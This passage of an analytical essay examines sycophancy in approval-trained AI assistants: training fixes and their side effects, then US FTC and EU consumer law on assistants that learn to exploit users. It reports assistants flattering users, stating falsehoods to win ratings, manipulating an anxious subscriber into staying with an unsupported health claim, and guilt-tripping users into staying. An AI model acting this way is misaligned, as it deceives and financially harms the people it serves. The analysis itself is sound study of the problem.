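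Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief, because a separate penalty for each prompt would require too much computation and might not carry over to new prompts. The single penalty keeps sycophancy steady on average, but sycophancy can still rise for users with an unusually large reward gap, who may well be the gameable ones.

Any such penalty needs a detector for affirmation during training, which is hard to build because users often only imply what they believe, and an assistant can endorse a belief just by choosing which facts to mention. Training would also favour endorsements that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their correction, but they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

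OpenAI has used a similar approach in a product. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of prompts, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main fast model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying ones. These are large improvements, but the averages could fall this much even if the model still targeted a few users. And if the same kind of grader both trained and tested the model, the score may have fallen partly because the grader doesn't recognize some of the remaining sycophancy.

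### Modelling raters' mistakes

A reward model normally trusts every judgment equally. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary this trust by adding a weight w to the usual formula:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(w · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))), where w = σ(k · (θ − D))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold θ sets where trust starts to fall, and k sets how sharply it falls. When w is close to zero, the choice barely affects the scores.

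Suppose four people compare two answers to the house buyer, one affirming her belief and one correcting it, and three prefer the first. If all four are trusted equally, the affirming answer scores about 1.1 points higher. If the judge weights the three at 0.02 for suspected bias and the fourth at 0.98, the correcting answer scores about 3.5 points higher. The weight depends on the rater's choice as well as the question, so someone who resists a tempting mistake keeps nearly full weight.

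Horter and colleagues tested this on a dataset of about 29,000 decision problems covering 29 biases. They turned each problem into a choice between an unbiased answer and a biased one, and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. Before training, the model chose the unbiased answer 42.4 percent of the time. Standard training on these labels cut that to about 1.8 percent, whereas training with varying trust raised it to 67.6 percent. When biased labels outnumbered unbiased ones by five to one, the model trained with varying trust still chose the unbiased answer 53.5 percent of the time.

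No real rater produced these labels, and real answers seldom differ so neatly. The result also depends heavily on how well the judge recognizes each bias. The gain over standard training was more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognized more than 85 percent of the time, but at most one point for the four on which the judge did little better than guessing. So the method seems to work largely by replacing the raters' opinion with the judge's.

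Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism but reply that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. This defense is convincing for puzzles about probability. It is less convincing for a man who wants to invest in his friend's company, because a judge who sees only his thumbs-up can't tell whether he has made a mistake.

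### Asking after the consequences

Someone who rates advice straight away has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice can distort that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore delays the rating. A simulated user talks to the assistant about a product and makes a decision, then a language model simulates the outcome. The simulated user rates the assistant only after this. The outcome doesn't depend on how the assistant described the product, so the assistant can't earn a better rating by raising false hopes.

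In their main experiment, the assistant advised shoppers who needed a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but couldn't see which products had it. As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose while the shoppers' purchases got worse. In one example, the assistant falsely told a shopper that two televisions had 8K resolution. The researchers then had 200 people use models trained in one way or the other:

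| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A decision scored −1 if the product lacked the required feature, 0 if the person bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. The first row is the most worrying for developers, because an A/B test based on immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between the two models.

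This experiment is about missing information more than cognitive bias, since even a rational shopper could have believed the false claim. But later ratings should also help with people's tendency to overweight the present, because the rater has by then seen the delayed harm. They should help less with confirmation bias, since an investor who explains away every failure may still praise the advice after losing his money.

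The simulator also has to predict outcomes accurately. It can look up a television's resolution, but not future house prices. If it also assumes that prices never fall, it will show the house buyer getting richer, and the assistant that encouraged her will get a good rating. Liang and colleagues point out that the assistant has no incentive to make the simulator's errors worse, but training can still reward advice that matches those errors. They also acknowledge that longer chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations.

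Using real outcomes avoids the simulator's errors, but outcomes take time and involve luck. Some mistakes are also never discovered. In the human study, people who didn't buy anything had no new information when they gave their second rating. An assistant trained on such ratings could avoid blame by talking people out of purchases, much as Williams and colleagues' booking assistant talked users out of their trips.

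### Relying less on approval

Developers could have people rate answers to prompts that others wrote, which should reduce sycophancy if Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about shared beliefs is right. But this would not help when raters like a warm tone or happen to share the house buyer's belief. These raters would also know less about what the user wanted.

Shapira and colleagues also see their results as support for feedback based on written rules or on other AI models, which need not inherit raters' biases. Such feedback can still inherit some of them. OLMo 3 became more sycophantic during preference training even though no human rated its answers. Liang and colleagues found that AI feedback given without hindsight did worse than their method, presumably because an optimistic answer can mislead an AI judge too.

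A written rule against flattery still has to be applied, and it can fail if training gives user ratings too much weight. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company launched the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. But consistency with the Spec was only one of the things the company rewarded, along with whether answers were correct, helpful, safe and liked by users.

With GPT-5, OpenAI penalized sycophancy but also used approval to train a new router, which selects the model that answers each ChatGPT message. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included how often users preferred a response, when they switched models, and measured correctness. If users preferred the more flattering of two models, the router could learn to choose it more often, even if neither model had been trained on their ratings.

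OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an update, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced by 65 to 80 percent the responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour towards people in distress. Consulting experts makes sense when users are in no state to judge the advice they get, though OpenAI itself defined the desired behaviour.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That value is much closer to a person's own informed standards than a thumbs-up is. But according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI's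 current models don't yet fully follow the new Spec, and the company is still exploring ways to train them to do so.

### When one bias replaces another

The main objection to correcting biases one at a time is that the pressure to score well remains. Suppose that 20 percent of the base policy's answers affirm the house buyer's belief and score 1.0, 70 percent correct it and score 0.5, and 10 percent cheerfully avoid the subject and score 0.9. At a pressure of 4, with the smallest penalty that keeps affirming answers at 20 percent, evasive answers rise to 33 percent, compared with 19 percent without the penalty. The penalty still helps, since 47 percent of answers correct her instead of 26 percent, but it also increases evasion, which the detector doesn't count.

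Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show a similar effect in real training. They trained a small Llama model with a reward model and subtracted points for longer answers. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (short chunks of text), as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Training without the penalty caused neither change.

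Lamparth and colleagues plausibly suggest that a length penalty further discourages hedging, because hedging takes extra words and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. The drop in accuracy may have a simpler cause, such as shorter answers leaving less room for reasoning.

Sycophancy did not change significantly in that experiment, but it could in others. The researchers examined 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit users whom the community had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the user were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for the model and the post. Penalizing long answers might therefore make an assistant side with the user more often.

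Fein and colleagues tried to remove biases from the reward model itself. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers. They averaged these lists separately for hedged and direct answers, for example, and subtracted the difference between the two averages from the model's internal calculations. This reduced biases about length, uncertainty and the order of answers, with at most a small loss of accuracy on a standard benchmark. It didn't work for sycophancy, because they couldn't make the reward model agree less with users who were wrong without either making it agree less with users who were right or causing other problems.

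They also found that some corrections go too far. Several newer reward models were trained on data curated to remove the preference for long answers. These models now penalize long answers, and sometimes score a short wrong answer above a longer correct one.

Developers can easily miss such side effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that overshoots or moves the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. This is because the trained model will write different answers from those in the test. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing at least two different starting models against the corrected reward, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to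 rule out these side effects. But twelve did improve the resulting answers, so the missing evidence doesn't mean that corrections usually fail.

Penalties and adjustments to the reward model target manipulative behavior that someone has already noticed, but the ratings continue to reward the rest. Discounting biased judgments gets closer to the cause, but only works for biases the judge can recognize. Ratings given after the outcome address the cause most directly, because they change what people are approving of and don't require anyone to identify the bias first. They suit a purchase that disappoints within a week, but the outcome of advice on retirement savings may arrive decades after the developer has replaced the model. In that case, the developer has to decide in advance what good advice looks like and find someone other than the user to judge it.

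## Would US law treat learned exploitation as unfair or deceptive?

US law could treat some learned exploitation as unfair or deceptive, because a regulator doesn't have to prove that the company meant to exploit anyone. The case is strongest when an assistant makes a false or unsupported claim about a product its user pays for, and much weaker when the assistant says nothing false and the user could easily have chosen otherwise.

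The main federal law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and states have similar laws. Unfairness and deception are separate tests, so a practice can be unfair without deceiving anyone.

### The unfairness test

Congress wrote the unfairness test into statute in 1994, as 15 U.S.C. 45(n). The FTC may call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The test comes from an FTC policy statement (1980), which explains each part.

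Substantial injury usually means lost money, though unwarranted risks to health and safety can count too. A small harm to many people may be enough. Emotional harm ordinarily isn't enough, although the FTC said it might be in an extreme case where people also suffer a clear, tangible injury.

The FTC normally trusts consumers to look after themselves and says it does not "second-guess the wisdom of particular consumer decisions". It intervenes when a seller unreasonably "creates or takes advantage of an obstacle" to free choice. The words "takes advantage of" matter because a seller that exploits a cognitive bias usually didn't create it. The FTC's examples include a company whose workers took furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the owners bought something, and the promotion of fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients. But the FTC conceded that "undue influence" in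 advertising is hard to define, and said it would act only against practices that are close to coercion and cause significant injury.

### The deception test

Under a second FTC policy statement (1983), a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that is likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to find anyone who was actually misled.

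An advertiser isn't liable for every foolish misunderstanding, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if a practice "affects or is directed primarily to a particular group", the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond. Terminally ill people, for instance, may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims about a cure. The word "affects" could cover an assistant that learned to treat anxious users differently, even if nobody at the company chose to target them. A company could dispute this reading, because elsewhere the statement refers only to practices "targeted" at a group.

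The FTC generally does not challenge opinions if consumers understand their source. It can, however, act against an opinion that is not honestly held, that misrepresents its basis, or that a reasonable listener would take as a statement of fact.

### What the company intended

Neither test requires a bad motive. The FTC used to consider whether a practice was unethical or unscrupulous, but in 1980 it said it had never relied on that factor alone and would not do so in future. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, criticizes much of the agency's recent thinking about AI but agrees it is well settled that motive is irrelevant to deception.

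Intent can still make a case easier to prove. If a seller meant to convey a claim, the FTC presumes that consumers who understood it that way were reasonable, and infers that the claim mattered to them. If the assistant learned to make the claim without the seller intending it, the agency couldn't rely on intent for either point and might need a survey instead. An internal audit showing that the claim was false could help, because the FTC also presumes that a claim mattered if the seller knew or should have known it was false.

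Intent can also affect refunds. Under a 2021 Supreme Court decision, the FTC can't go straight to court for refunds under Section 5 alone. It must first win an administrative order, then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Proving this would be difficult if the company didn't know what its assistant had learned.

### What the dark-pattern cases established

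In a 2022 report on dark patterns, FTC staff applied these tests to designs that create false beliefs, hide important terms, lead to unauthorized charges or undermine privacy choices. They advised companies to check whether customers understand what they're agreeing to, as well as how a design affects clicks and sales. This advice also suits an assistant trained on ratings and renewals, since it concerns what a company measures rather than what it intended.

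Later that year, Epic Games agreed to pay $245 million over purchases in its game Fortnite. The FTC alleged that a confusing button layout led players to buy things by accident, for example while waking the game from sleep mode, and that Epic locked the accounts of people who disputed charges. Those were unfairness claims. Players lost money and could hardly avoid charges they didn't know they were incurring.

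The FTC alleged that Amazon enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made them go through four pages to cancel. Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for consumers. The FTC relied heavily on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA). ROSCA requires companies to disclose a subscription's important terms before they take payment details, and to get customers' informed consent (Mufarrige, 2026, *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*). They must also provide a simple way to stop the charges.

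Both cases involved people who didn't agree to a charge or struggled to end one. The FTC didn't have to argue in either case that a company had talked customers into wanting something that was bad for them. An assistant that exploits a bias may do that, so the precedents don't settle whether learned exploitation is unfair or deceptive.

### An anxious subscriber

Suppose a woman pays $30 a month for an assistant, which she mostly uses to talk through her worries about money. The free version would do everything she needs. When she asks whether she should cancel, the assistant tells her that she deserves the support and that people who cancel usually become more anxious. It doesn't mention the free version. She keeps her plan for another ten months and pays $300.

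Nobody at the company asked for replies like this one. The company trained the assistant on thumbs-up ratings and renewals, and such replies did well on both with anxious users. When calmer users ask the same question, the assistant tells them about the free version.

Injury is the easiest part of the unfairness test to meet. Suppose 50,000 anxious subscribers ask this question in a year. In a randomized test, 60 percent keep their plan after the trained assistant's reply, compared with 40 percent after a reply from a copy trained without ratings or renewals. The extra 10,000 subscribers pay $300 each, or $3 million in total. The company could answer that many of them are glad they stayed. An informed-choice test would help settle this. If only 40 percent keep their plan when they also read about the free version, most of the extra subscribers probably wouldn't have stayed had they known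 about it.

Avoidability is the weakest part. Unlike the Fortnite players, the woman knew what she was paying, and she could have looked at the pricing page and cancelled in a minute. The FTC would have to argue that the assistant exploited her anxiety and that the anxiety was an obstacle to free choice. The example of the cancer patients helps, but that case was mainly about deception. The 1980 statement also cites a dance studio whose salesmen refused to let a customer leave the room until she had signed a contract, but that is not much like sending a kind message.

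The FTC would do better to focus on what the woman couldn't see. She didn't know her anxiety had changed the advice, and could have found out only by posing as a calmer customer. The assistant also didn't mention the free version. That omission resembles another of the FTC's examples, in which sellers withhold critical information about price or performance.

Whether the benefits outweigh the injury depends on which practice the FTC challenges. Training on approval as a whole has large benefits, because people often approve of clear and useful answers. But hiding the free version from anxious customers has hardly any, since the assistant could comfort the woman and still tell her about it. The FTC also has to weigh the drawbacks of a remedy, including weaker incentives to innovate. If an order banned particular phrases, the assistant might only learn new ones, so requiring regular tests of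 what anxious customers choose would make more sense.

Deception is more straightforward to argue, at least for the sentence "People who cancel usually become more anxious," which is a factual claim about health and about what the product does. The FTC presumes that such claims matter to consumers, and it treats advertising claims made without a reasonable basis as deceptive. If the company has no evidence for this claim, the FTC has a good case without mentioning cognitive bias.

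"You deserve the support" is harder to challenge because it is an opinion, and it isn't clear what it would mean for a language model to hold an opinion honestly. The FTC could argue that the assistant misrepresented the basis of its opinion, because a reasonable user would think the advice depended on her needs, when training had shaped it to win ratings and renewals. Failing to mention the free version is a deceptive omission if the conversation left her believing she had to pay or lose the assistant altogether.

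The FTC would have to show that the assistant's replies made people keep paying, or were likely to. It presumably wouldn't have to show that approval training produced those replies, because neither the unfairness test nor the deception test depends on how a company came to engage in a practice. Auditors find the link between training and replies the hardest to establish from outside. It would still matter for the remedy, since an order to remove ratings from the reward would achieve little if something else caused the replies. The best evidence for both links is in the company's own records, which the FTC can demand in an investigation.

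ROSCA would help only in some versions of the case. If the woman has to cancel by talking to the assistant, its reassurance becomes part of the cancellation process, and the FTC could argue that the process isn't simple. That argument is weak if there is a cancel button in her settings.

### When the chat is free

Now suppose the assistant is free. The unfairness test doesn't require that a consumer paid the company, or that the company gained from the harm. The man who put his savings into a friend's start-up after a free chat still lost money. But in many free conversations the harm is less tangible:

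| What the user loses | Could it count as substantial injury? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Savings invested in a friend's start-up | Yes, because it is money | He could have asked someone else, and the start-up may have failed through bad luck |
| Health, after an assistant encouraged drug use | Yes, as an unwarranted health risk | He may have taken the drug anyway |
| Satisfaction with friendships | Ordinarily not, because the harm is emotional | The measured effect is small |
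| A minute at each goodbye | Possibly, if enough people lose one | The FTC ignores trivial harms |

The case for injury in the last row depends heavily on adding up small losses. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, a companion's "one more thing" kept people in the conversation 82 seconds longer than a neutral farewell did. If users said goodbye to an app a million times a day and the effect was the same each time, they would spend almost 23,000 extra hours a day on it. The FTC would still have to show that an extra minute of conversation is an injury.

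Deception may fit free chats better. Under the 1983 statement, injury is likely whenever a false claim would change what a reasonable consumer chooses or does with a product. A companion's claim that it will suffer if the user leaves is false or at least unsupported, and it may well affect how long the user stays. The company could reply that adults know the character is fictional.

### The FTC's proposal on steering

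In July 2026, the FTC published a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which could extend deception law to the way companies train their models. The FTC (2026) argues that a company may be deceiving its customers if it skews its AI's answers to serve an ideological aim that it hasn't disclosed. The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments, and the comment period closed on 31 July. The policy statement would not be binding law even if the FTC finalized it.

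The FTC reasons that AI companies have told consumers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems are meant to give the best output possible within technical and resource limits. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, quotes the agency's view that truth and accuracy "are in many cases implicit objectives in requests to AI systems". By this reasoning, a company that secretly pursues another goal misleads its users.

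On its face, this theory could cover sycophancy. A house buyer who asks whether prices can fall wants the truth, but an assistant trained on approval has partly learned to give answers people like. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, describes the theory as covering undisclosed "ideological or other objectives". Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws* also describes it as extending deception law to model design and optimization.

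A developer could argue, among other defences, that it chose to reward approval but didn't choose the flattery that resulted. The FTC is targeting deliberate steering, and the proposal largely leaves out "hallucinations", the errors that come from technical limits. Learned flattery falls somewhere between the two. This defence was more convincing before OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update in 2025. Developers now know that rewarding approval can produce flattery, so one that finds it in its own audit and releases the model anyway has chosen to accept it.

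The FTC also accepts that AI systems pursue several objectives at once, and that users often expect this. People may well expect an assistant to be warm as well as accurate, so the agency would need evidence of the limits of those expectations.

Disclosure could also defeat a deception claim. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains that companies could change what users expect by repeatedly and clearly disclosing which objectives their systems prioritize. A notice that the company trains its assistant partly on user ratings might then protect the company even if the assistant's answers don't improve. The anxious subscriber could read the notice every day and still not realize that this training led the assistant to tell her to keep her plan. Disclosure would be less likely to defeat an unfairness claim, but the proposal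 covers only deception.

The FTC is also studying companion chatbots. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they test for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. Through such a study, the FTC can obtain records of testing and training that outside auditors rarely see, although the orders are not accusations of lawbreaking.

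### The states

State attorneys general have challenged sycophancy more directly. In December 2025, dozens of them wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. The following month, Kentucky sued the developer of Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots endangered children.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI makes money when ChatGPT affirms whatever users tell it, because longer conversations supply training data and lead people to buy more expensive subscriptions.

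One of its examples resembles that of the anxious subscriber. According to the complaint, ChatGPT convinced a man named Allan Brooks that he had made a great mathematical discovery, then told him he would need a paid subscription to work it out fully. He bought one immediately. A former OpenAI safety researcher later found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86 percent of their communications and flattered him in 91 percent.

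Florida's main unfairness count lists ten practices. The list doesn't name sycophancy, but the count incorporates the earlier allegations about it. In the two closest items, Florida alleges that OpenAI offers a dangerous product with features that "promote compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use", and that the product falsely represents itself as having human emotions to earn users' trust and keep them engaged. The other items include failing to warn of ChatGPT's dangers, releasing it without adequate safety testing, and not verifying users' ages. A second unfairness count concerns children's data.

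Florida can use a broader test of unfairness than the FTC can. Its courts have described an unfair practice as one that offends public policy and is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers", which includes the ethical factor that the FTC gave up in 1980. Florida also pleads the federal three-part test. On whether consumers could avoid the harm, it alleges that people can't protect themselves because OpenAI makes no effort to tell them about the dangers. OpenAI could point to its public posts about sycophancy, one of which Florida quotes, though a company blog post is unlikely to reach most users.

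Florida repeatedly alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT this way on purpose. OpenAI says the sycophancy of April 2025 came from several training changes that had each looked beneficial. If a court accepted that explanation, much of Florida's argument about intent would fail, but the unfairness claim could survive. Civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation require only that OpenAI "knew or should have known" its conduct was unfair or deceptive. OpenAI has acknowledged that its staff discussed the risk of sycophancy before the launch, which could help Florida meet that standard.

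### Free speech

The First Amendment limits what the government can do about an assistant's answers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a private company's choices in selecting and presenting other people's speech are themselves expression. Sayyed argues that training a model may involve similar editorial judgment, though the Court left the status of AI open. Fentonmiller adds in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) that the Court has given full protection to video games, which are also interactive software sold for profit. Noble and Tsukayama object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026) that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

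These objections are weak when applied to a false claim that people who cancel become more anxious. Fraud is a traditional exception to free-speech protection, and Sayyed himself accepts that ordinary deception law applies to specific, testable claims about what an AI product can do. The ACLU (2026) also distinguishes uses of AI that involve protected speech from those that don't.

They are much stronger when an assistant advises someone about their marriage. As Sayyed points out, such a question has many defensible answers and no single best one for the FTC to find. A rule that penalized an assistant for siding with its user, but not for criticizing them, might also discriminate by viewpoint. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided in March 2026, the Supreme Court applied rigorous scrutiny to that kind of rule even for licensed professionals talking to one client.

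The FTC could judge harm by what users choose once they know the facts, so officials wouldn't have to decide which advice was right. This test would help prove injury but wouldn't remove the constitutional problem, because an order would still change what the assistant says. An order to stop rewarding the assistant for renewals would be easier to defend than one that listed approved answers.

A developer that argues nobody chose the flattery would also have trouble defending it as its own editorial judgment. In *Moody*, Justice Barrett questioned whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions to a language model. The developer could reply that rewarding what users like is itself an editorial policy, much as a newspaper might print more of the columns its readers enjoy.

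### Agency overreach

Critics have accused the FTC of overreach before. In 1978, it proposed limiting advertisements for sugary foods during children's television programmes. The *Washington Post* warned that the agency would become a "great national nanny", and Congress cut back the agency's powers. In *The FTC's Use of Unfairness Authority* (2003), J. Howard Beales, then director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, wrote that the agency had misused its unfairness powers in the 1970s to legislate against what it saw as violations of public policy.

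The three-part test was a response to that problem, and it rules out many weak claims about learned exploitation. The FTC can't ban flattery just because officials find it distasteful, or stop a man from backing his friend when he knows the odds and still wants to. It has to show a substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid.

Critics of the July proposal say the FTC has again gone beyond its powers. The proposal suggests that federal law overrides some state AI laws, such as Colorado's, because complying with them could lead companies to deceive users. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that only Congress can override state laws in this way, and that it has so far declined to. The dispute has little bearing on sycophancy, since an FTC case against an exploitative assistant wouldn't need to override any state law.

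The objection about evidence matters more. Fentonmiller notes that the FTC doesn't identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. According to Sayyed, the FTC's main evidence that companies train models to distort facts is one news report about an employee's remarks. The agency also cites a finding that, over 90 percent of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. Sayyed points out that this shows people rely on the answers, but doesn't show what they think the company trained the assistant to do.

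Sayyed also objects that the FTC's examples of steering all involve left-wing ideology. He proposes a neutral rule that would apply to any undisclosed objective, provided there is evidence that consumers expected something else and that the difference matters to them. That rule would suit sycophancy better than the FTC's. He suggests that the agency first use its power to order industry studies to find out what companies promise, what consumers expect and whether the steering happens. For sycophancy, the FTC could ask developers to compare their models' answers before and after approval training, and survey users about which they thought they were getting.

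## Would EU law prohibit it?

EU consumer law gives regulators a good case against an assistant that has learned to reassure anxious users into keeping a costly subscription. They don't have to prove that the company intended this, or that it caused substantial injury, as US regulators must. Consumer law is weaker when a free chat leads to a bad decision about something else, such as a friend's start-up. The AI Act can cover decisions like that, but only if the harm is significant.

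### The ban on unfair practices

The main law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which every member state has written into national law. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace it, explains that the directive covers practices before, during and after a sale. The directive applies to any trader who targets consumers in the EU, so it can apply to a US company whose assistant talks a customer in Lisbon out of cancelling.

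Under the directive's general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. Professional diligence is the skill and care that people can reasonably expect from an honest trader in that field. A practice distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. Such decisions include buying a product, keeping it and choosing to do nothing, so a subscriber who considers cancelling but doesn't has made one.

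A misleading or aggressive practice is unfair if it is likely to change a consumer's transactional decision, without a separate check on diligence. A practice is misleading if it contains false information, deceives people through its presentation, or leaves out important information they need. It is aggressive if it significantly impairs their freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to pressure a consumer, even without any threat of force, in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, such as falsely claiming that a product can cure an illness.

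Authorities can order a trader to stop an unfair practice without proving intention, negligence or actual loss. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company gave one customer the wrong end date for the period he had paid for, and as a result he paid two providers at once. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that this was a misleading practice even though it was unintentional and affected only him. The ruling that one affected customer is enough helps with chatbots, because an assistant may never write the same reply twice.

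### Can the average consumer be biased?

Lewis Silkin's *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024) quotes the standard wording, which describes the average consumer as "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". A company could argue that such a person would see through flattery or look up the cheaper plan herself.

The Court of Justice considered in *Compass Banca* (2024) whether the average consumer can have cognitive biases. An Italian bank had offered customers a personal loan together with an unrelated insurance policy. The Italian consumer authority was concerned that this framing might make people think they could not get the loan without the insurance. According to the blog Recent developments in European Consumer Law (2024), the bank said it had made clear that the loan did not depend on the policy. The authority asked the bank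 to leave seven days between the two contracts. When the bank did not, the authority found the practice aggressive, and the bank challenged that decision.

The Court held that a practice can distort the behaviour of a reasonably well-informed person, and that courts may take cognitive biases into account. But according to the summary in IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), a risk of bias alone does not necessarily mean that a practice materially distorts behaviour. An authority has to show that the practice did so, or was likely to, in the circumstances. Offering a loan and insurance together is therefore not automatically unfair.

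Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) call the ruling a "cautious update" in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*. Many scholars had hoped for more, because they think the model of a rational, informed consumer ignores companies' power over people online. Poznański partly criticizes the judgment in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, but agrees that it lets authorities consider the limits of people's decision-making. That reading seems right. An authority can now use psychological evidence about a bias, but it still needs evidence about the specific practice it is examining.

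The ruling also leaves a gap, because the Court says that a practice escapes the ban if it would mislead only "a very credulous or naïve consumer" (Luzak, 2025, *European “consumer” notion*). Luzak finds this reassuring, but an assistant may learn to exploit exactly these people.

### When only a few users are susceptible

The directive partly fills this gap with two rules about groups. If a trader directs a practice at a particular group, the authority assesses it from the perspective of the average member of that group. It does the same if the practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a "clearly identifiable group" who are particularly vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee this.

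These rules matter because training can produce an assistant that behaves well with 98 percent of users and badly with the rest, and it would look harmless if judged by its effect on the average user. A company could say it never directed anything at the other 2 percent and didn't know who they were. But the assistant can tell them apart well enough to answer them differently, as an auditor can show by changing one sentence about the user. It is less clear whether a group counts as "clearly identifiable" if only a language model can recognize it.

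Foreseeability should be easier to establish. The test is what a trader could reasonably be expected to foresee, so it can be met even if the company never checked whether its assistant exploits biases. Any developer that rewards user approval has had reason to check since the GPT-4o episode.

The directive's list of vulnerabilities is old-fashioned, and a woman who worries about money doesn't obviously have an infirmity. Under the Commission's 2021 guidance, vulnerability can also depend on a person's situation and can come and go. But the guidance isn't binding, and a court could keep to the narrower list.

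### What the trader has to know

One part of the directive does depend on what the trader knows. When an authority decides whether a practice is aggressive, one factor it considers is whether the trader exploited a misfortune or circumstance "of which the trader is aware" and which is grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. A funeral director who sells an expensive coffin to a grieving widow knows about her loss, but when a subscriber tells an assistant that she can't sleep for worry, perhaps nobody at the company knows.

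This wording requires the company to be aware of her circumstances, not of the tactic, so claiming that it never knew what the assistant had learned in training doesn't help it much. The company would do better to argue that a message in a database isn't knowledge. An authority could reply that the company could hardly have denied knowing if she had told a human salesperson, and that it shouldn't be better off for having replaced the salesperson with software. The directive doesn't settle this. A memory feature that stores "user is anxious about debt" and uses it in later replies, or an internal audit that sorted users by how anxious they sounded, would strengthen the authority's case considerably.

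Awareness is also only one of several factors, so a practice can be aggressive without it. Awareness plays no part in the rules on misleading practices or in the general test. Under the 2021 guidance on dark patterns, a trader need not have intended them, and professional diligence includes taking appropriate steps to make sure a design doesn't distort people's decisions. By the same reasoning, a company that rewards an assistant for renewals, and never tests how this affects the assistant's replies about cancelling, has probably not taken enough care.

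### The anxious subscriber in Lisbon

Suppose the anxious subscriber lives in Lisbon, and the same reply persuades her to keep her €30 plan for another ten months.

As in the US, the easiest argument is that the reply misleads her. An authority can ask the company for evidence that cancelling makes people more anxious, and treat the statement as false if the company has none. Failing to mention the free version may be a misleading omission, since someone deciding whether to keep a paid plan needs to know that the free one would do everything she uses the paid one for.

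Without the false sentence, the authority would have to rely more on the general test. In the randomized comparison from the US example, the reply raises the share of anxious subscribers who keep their plan from 40 to 60 percent. This shows that the reply changes decisions, but not that it impairs people's ability to make an informed one, because good advice changes decisions too. To show impairment, the authority would also want the informed-choice test.

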